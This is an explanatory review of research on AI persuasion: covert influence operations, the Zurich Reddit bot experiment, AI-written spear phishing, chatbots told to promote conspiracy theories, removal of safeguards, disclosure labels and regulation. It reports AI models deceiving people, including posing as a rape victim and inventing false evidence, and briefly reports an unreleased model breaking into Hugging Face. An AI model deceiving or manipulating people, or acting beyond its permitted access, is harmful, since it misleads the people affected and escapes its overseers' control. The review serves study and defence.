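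Tadepalli, Simon and Linch therefore disagree mainly about how well the present predicts the future. The shortage of attention is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon swing elections, where millions of people have to change their minds. It offers less protection when only a few people need to be persuaded. One of Linch's examples is convincing a general that the other generals support a coup. An AI that already worked for the general every day would not have to compete for attention, and polls could not measure whether it had succeeded.

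### How influence operations come to light

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Most of what outsiders know about AI's role comes from operations that were caught. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, which covered five operations that used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

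Investigators can look for an operation in what it publishes, how its accounts behave, or outside information such as a developer's records or an insider's tip. Content is most useful for detection when it contains a falsehood that someone can check. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 cases, 71 of them broadly political. Of the 112, 58 misrepresented prominent politicians, most often through fake video or audio of them announcing policies or doing things they had never done. Collections like this one probably overrepresent impersonations relative to ordinary policy arguments posted by fake accounts, because a politician can deny making a speech but nobody can refute those arguments in the same way.

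Behaviour can expose accounts whose posts look normal. Accounts created on the same day that post at the same hours and mostly praise one another are suspicious whatever they write. Better arguments don't hide those patterns, so an operation can become more persuasive without becoming harder to find. It becomes harder to find when its accounts act independently and post rarely, which AI also makes easier.

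From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months, adapted to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from the user's earlier posts. Each account averaged about one comment every three days, no more than a keen human user might write.

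Linch reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. They did so partly by lying about who they were, with one AI posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended and the researchers had told the moderators about it. Persuasion was easier than usual on this forum because everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments. But the forum also had attentive moderators and experienced debaters, who did not stop the accounts.

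Developers have an advantage over forum moderators because they can see what a customer asked a model to do. A request for 50 comments in different voices, all supporting one party, suggests manipulation even if each comment looks harmless. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media. Claude wrote their posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their content went viral. Anthropic found the operation with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations to help its staff look for misuse.

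That operation seems to have aimed at long-term contact with real users, and a measure of how widely posts spread would largely miss that contact. Anthropic could not tell from its records whether the operation changed anyone's mind, and it would have had no records of the operation if the operators had used a model they could download and run themselves.

The same problem arises when outsiders expose an operation, because finding fake accounts doesn't measure their effect. Tadepalli mentions that an organisation called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that they convinced anyone, and he may well be right.

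### Whether the effects are small or merely unseen

If AI persuasion is hard to detect, a lack of evidence for it might only reflect poor detection. How much this matters depends on investigators' chance of finding an effective operation when one exists. Suppose there were ten such operations, and investigators had an independent 20% chance of finding each. They would miss all ten about 11% of the time, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that there were fewer than ten. If the chance were 5%, they would miss all ten about 60% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence.

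Nobody knows how many operations there are, and the ones investigators catch are probably less skilled than average. An operator careless enough to have ChatGPT reply to its own posts is likely to make other mistakes. The Zurich experiment shows that skilled covert persuasion can go unnoticed for months, at least on a small scale.

Comparing separate methods of detection would give a rough estimate of how many operations they all miss. For example, one team might search a platform by content and find 40 operations, while another searches by account behaviour and finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50, which suggests that it catches about 40% of all operations. Its own 40 would then imply a total of about 100. The two teams found 70 between them, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes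 that operations found by content are no more likely than others to be found by behaviour. If careless operators are easy to find by both methods, the true total is higher than 100.

A platform could also test its defences by planting harmless accounts that imitate an operation and counting how many its staff catch. The share caught would be the true positive rate, and the share of real users the staff wrongly accused would be the false positive rate.

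Researchers can measure the effect of persuasion without having to detect it if they decide who receives it. For example, a campaign could have a chatbot text a random half of its voters, then survey both halves after the election. If the two groups gave the same answers, a failure to detect the AI could not explain the result. Velez and colleagues used this design to test covert persuasion. Their experiment is better evidence than any number of exposed operations because they knew who had received the covert chatbot. Those people's views had hardly moved.

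Their result therefore favours the explanation that the effects really are small, at least for a chatbot that waits for a topic to arise. It can't rule out effects from fake people on social media or from long emotional relationships with a chatbot, or effects on the few people whose decisions matter most. Election results can rule out large effects of those kinds on the general public, but not small ones, and the effects of opposing campaigns that both used AI might cancel out.

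### Phishing

A fraudster needs to persuade far fewer people than a political campaign does. A reply rate of 1.7% would disappoint a candidate, but it would give a fraudster who sent a million messages 17,000 possible victims. We therefore cannot judge the harm from scams by the lack of visible effects on elections.

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. It is also unusual because an email provider's filter normally examines the message before the recipient sees it, so persuasion matters only for the messages that get through.

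Heiding and colleagues measured both sides in 2024, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their tool searched the internet for information about each target and used a language model to write a personal email. They sent different kinds of email to 101 people, or about 25 per group:

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
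|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a fair-sized difference between the three personalised versions, but the gap between them and ordinary phishing is too large to be due to chance. Since AI did no better than the experts, it mainly lowered the cost. Researching individual targets used to be worth a fraudster's time only when the targets were valuable, and Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are many targets.

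They also asked language models to judge whether emails were malicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, detected well over 90% of the phishing emails, including some that people had thought harmless, and raised few false alarms. So in 2024, language models matched human experts at writing these emails and were also good at recognising them. Developers have since replaced these models several times.

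Filtering and persuasion can be combined in one unit, which is rarely possible elsewhere:

clicks = emails sent × share that passes the filter × share of recipients who click

The table applies the two click rates to 1,000,000 emails, with invented figures for the filter.

| Share of phishing blocked | Clicks at a 12% click rate | Clicks at a 54% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120,000 | 540,000 |
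| 95% | 6,000 | 27,000 |
| 99% | 1,200 | 5,400 |
| 99.9% | 120 | 540 |

Personalised emails produce 4.5 times as many clicks as generic ones, regardless of what share the filter blocks. But improving the filter from blocking 95% of emails to 99% cuts clicks by four-fifths, which slightly more than offsets that increase. In this case, detection can keep pace with a large rise in persuasive skill even if recipients get no better at spotting fraud.

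The calculation assumes that personalised emails are no better at passing the filter. Filters check many things that persuasive wording can't change, such as whether the sender's address is genuine, how old a linked website is, and whether thousands of other people have received the same message. But sending each person a different email weakens the check for duplicate messages, and a fraudster who takes over a colleague's real account passes the address check.

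Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Most of those messages are crude and sent in bulk, so the figure is weak evidence of how many carefully targeted emails it stops. A provider also can't make its filter as strict as it likes, because stricter filters block more genuine emails. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who receives 100 genuine emails a day would lose one a day on average.

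Fraudsters can avoid filters by phoning people or using a messaging service with weaker checks. The victim then has to recognise the deception alone, possibly during a long conversation with a patient and friendly AI. People also have to judge political persuasion without a filter's help. A lawful campaign's messages come from a genuine sender and link to a genuine website, so a filter would have to judge the argument itself.

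## Limits on the persuader that do not depend on detection

Spam filters, fact-checkers and lie detectors help only if they recognise a misleading message. Developers and lawmakers could instead make such messages harder to produce, or make their effects easier to undo. One option is to slow an AI down and shorten its messages, which removed its lead over coached debaters. But this would weaken honest persuasion too, so a better limit would mainly weaken misleading persuasion.

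### Whether truth has an advantage

Limits on the persuader would be less necessary if true claims were naturally more persuasive than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automatic fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

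The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse almost nothing. This model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The second experiment used standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards, and the effects were similar, at 11.9 and 12.9 points, because the standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily.

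Large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

People also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies higher than the one that argued against them, both for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to it, compared with 0.37 for the other chatbot. This may be because they had picked theories they found partly believable, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. These ratings are less certain than the effects on belief, because the chatbot that argued against the theories was rated higher in a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper.

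### Instructions to be accurate, and refusals

In the first two experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they again allowed invented evidence and tested four newer models. The table covers the conversations in which they told the model to promote the theory.

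| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

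The accuracy instruction cut GPT-4o's misleading effect by more than 60%, while its effect when arguing against conspiracies stayed at about 11 points. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not do so, and often argued against the theory once it began to list accurate facts. In the other 85%, it kept about 64% of the standard model's effect, or nearly 8 points. These figures imply that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop in the misleading effect, and failures to promote the theory account for the remainder. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, but reused the plan for the second experiment.

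GPT-5.2 was instructed to convince people of the theory and allowed to lie, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. People believed the theory less after talking to it. A capable model can therefore have a strong safeguard of this kind, but the other three results show that developers don't always provide one. Gemini raised belief by 16 points even though nearly nine-tenths of its supporting claims were false, so listeners' own judgment evidently gave them little protection.

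These safeguards still require some detection, but by the persuader instead of the listener. To obey an accuracy instruction, a model has to identify which of its claims are false. To refuse a request to mislead someone, it has to detect that this is what the request is for. Conspiracy theories are an easy case because the model's training data will usually include rebuttals of them. On a disputed policy, there may be no false conclusion to refuse. GPT-5.4, a later model from the same developer, was one of the AI persuaders that argued for assigned positions in the contests with debaters.

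Accurate claims can also mislead if they are selective. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy still rose by 11.5 points with standard GPT-4o and by 5.1 points with the version told to be accurate. An accuracy instruction can therefore remove most of the false claims and still leave a one-sided case that would pass a fact-check.

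### Who controls the model

A developer's safeguards protect people who use its chatbot directly. They can also protect the targets of a campaign that has to use the developer's model. GPT-5.2, for example, argued against the conspiracies it was told to promote. But if one model refuses, a campaign can switch to another, and three of the four newer models followed the researchers' instructions. One developer's refusals therefore help a campaign's targets only if the alternatives also refuse or are much less persuasive.

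These limits don't help at all if the campaign has its own copy of a model. The campaign can then write its own instructions and train away any refusals, much as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. It doesn't need the best model available, either. Extra training made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model anyone can download, as persuasive about politics as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may allow people to remove its safeguards.

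### What people repeat to others

AI may create false beliefs more easily than those beliefs spread from person to person. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

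Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This would slow the spread of a false belief, but it wouldn't protect someone who acts on it privately, for example by voting or buying a fake investment. It also wouldn't stop a campaign from posting through its own accounts.

### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

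Before they left, people who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory learned that it had probably given them false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. In the fourth, people whose chatbot had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation but kept their new views, so the corrections didn't simply make people doubt whatever they had just heard.

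The conditions were unusually good for correction. The correction came immediately, participants had to complete it, and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's instructions. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to find out who had been misled and what they had been told. Correction still requires detection, but someone with more evidence can do it later. For example, a platform that discovers a network of fake accounts could write to every user those accounts had contacted. The experiments don't show whether a correction would work as well after weeks or months.

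### Labels that disclose AI authorship

A law can require people to label AI-generated messages without anyone having to judge whether a message is misleading. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) note that the EU AI Act requires labels on AI-generated or manipulated content. They tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, and some participants saw no label.

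The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it (94.6%), but their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who saw no label (estimated difference 0.1 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), which rules out a large reduction. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older people, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

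Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. But how persuasive people judge an argument to be can differ from how much it changes their minds, which Gallegos and colleagues measured. Their result also agrees with the later UK experiment in which a prominent AI label on a campaigning chatbot made no difference. "Sponsored" labels also did little to change what shoppers chose.

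A label may have little effect because it identifies the author without giving any reason to doubt the argument. GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so it was reasonable to ignore the label and judge the message on its content. Labels would also be missing from the most harmful messages, because a covert operation has no reason to obey a labelling law.

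### Warnings before exposure

Another approach is to prepare people in advance. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that exposure to weakened arguments could build resistance to persuasion, much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. Modern versions, known as prebunking, usually teach people about manipulative techniques rather than specific false claims. In one field experiment, 90-second videos explaining tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies reached about 5.4 million YouTube users.

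This training seems to improve people's judgment of written claims and posts. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a briefing for US adults. But in five further studies with 7,286 people, also cited by *AI Watchdog*, training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

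There is less reason to expect the same benefit in conversations with AI. The most persuasive models rely on many factual-sounding claims, and a video about scapegoating doesn't help people spot an invented statistic. *AI Watchdog* points out that most of the evidence for prebunking comes from static media, so it is unclear whether it would work in conversations that mix helpful and manipulative replies.

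Orchinik and Rand's short warning, which halved political persuasion, makes people suspicious of the source without teaching them to recognise any tactics. It reduced persuasion by a similar amount across 16 political topics and with both factual and emotional appeals. However, it may also make people resist good arguments. *Just the Facts* is somewhat reassuring on this point, because telling people that the AI was trying to persuade them did not make it less effective at reducing conspiracy beliefs.

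Together, these results could mean that people who know an AI's aim discount a one-sided political case but still accept strong evidence. But the topics and disclosures differed, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. A direct test would give the same warning to people talking to honest and misleading chatbots about the same conspiracy theories.

### Developers' safety thresholds

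Some developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet.

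The last criterion is the most likely obstacle, because persuasion tends to work gradually and corrections can reverse it. But correcting a belief doesn't recover stolen money or change the result of an election. Persuasion is also easier to measure than many other risks, as the experiments with human participants show.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The investigations depend on detection, and none of these measures sets a level of persuasive skill at which OpenAI would delay a release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter.

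In August 2026, OpenAI announced it would revise the framework again after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion. *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still using the existing framework in September to classify its Astra model.

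Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and it remains in the April 2026 version. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

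Google calls this threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a substantial change, so it is unclear whether a 13-point shift in a single conversation would count. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may also consider whether rivals have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm one more model would add, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest.

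The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because Google expects that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. The evidence on unaided listeners gives that expectation limited support. The difficulty of getting people's attention supports it better, as do warnings and corrections if they reach people in time.

### What EU law prohibits

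In the EU, providers of the most advanced models have a legal duty to manage serious risks. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that providers following the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code must therefore assess manipulation even if its own framework omits it.

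The EU AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following apply:

- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- this causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made
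- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. The Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

To prove a breach, a regulator must learn that the system exists and then distinguish its methods from lawful persuasion, which text-based detectors do badly. A regulator that can obtain the company's instructions and records has better evidence than the public does. For example, the airline assistant's instruction to promote a voucher would reveal an aim that the conversation alone might not. But the regulator still needs a reason to investigate, and customers who suspect nothing won't complain.

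The regulator must also show that the AI changed someone's decision. In the shopping experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 22.4% with a search engine. If everyone who would have chosen a sponsored book with the search engine also did so with the chatbot, the chatbot caused about 63% of its users' sponsored choices (61.2 minus 22.4, divided by 61.2), but no one could tell which ones.

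The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could run a similar experiment on a company's chatbot and measure its effect directly. The experiment would show that the chatbot influenced people, but the regulator would still have to prove that the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive means. If an anonymous campaign ran its own copy of a model, the regulator would have to find the campaign before it could test the model.
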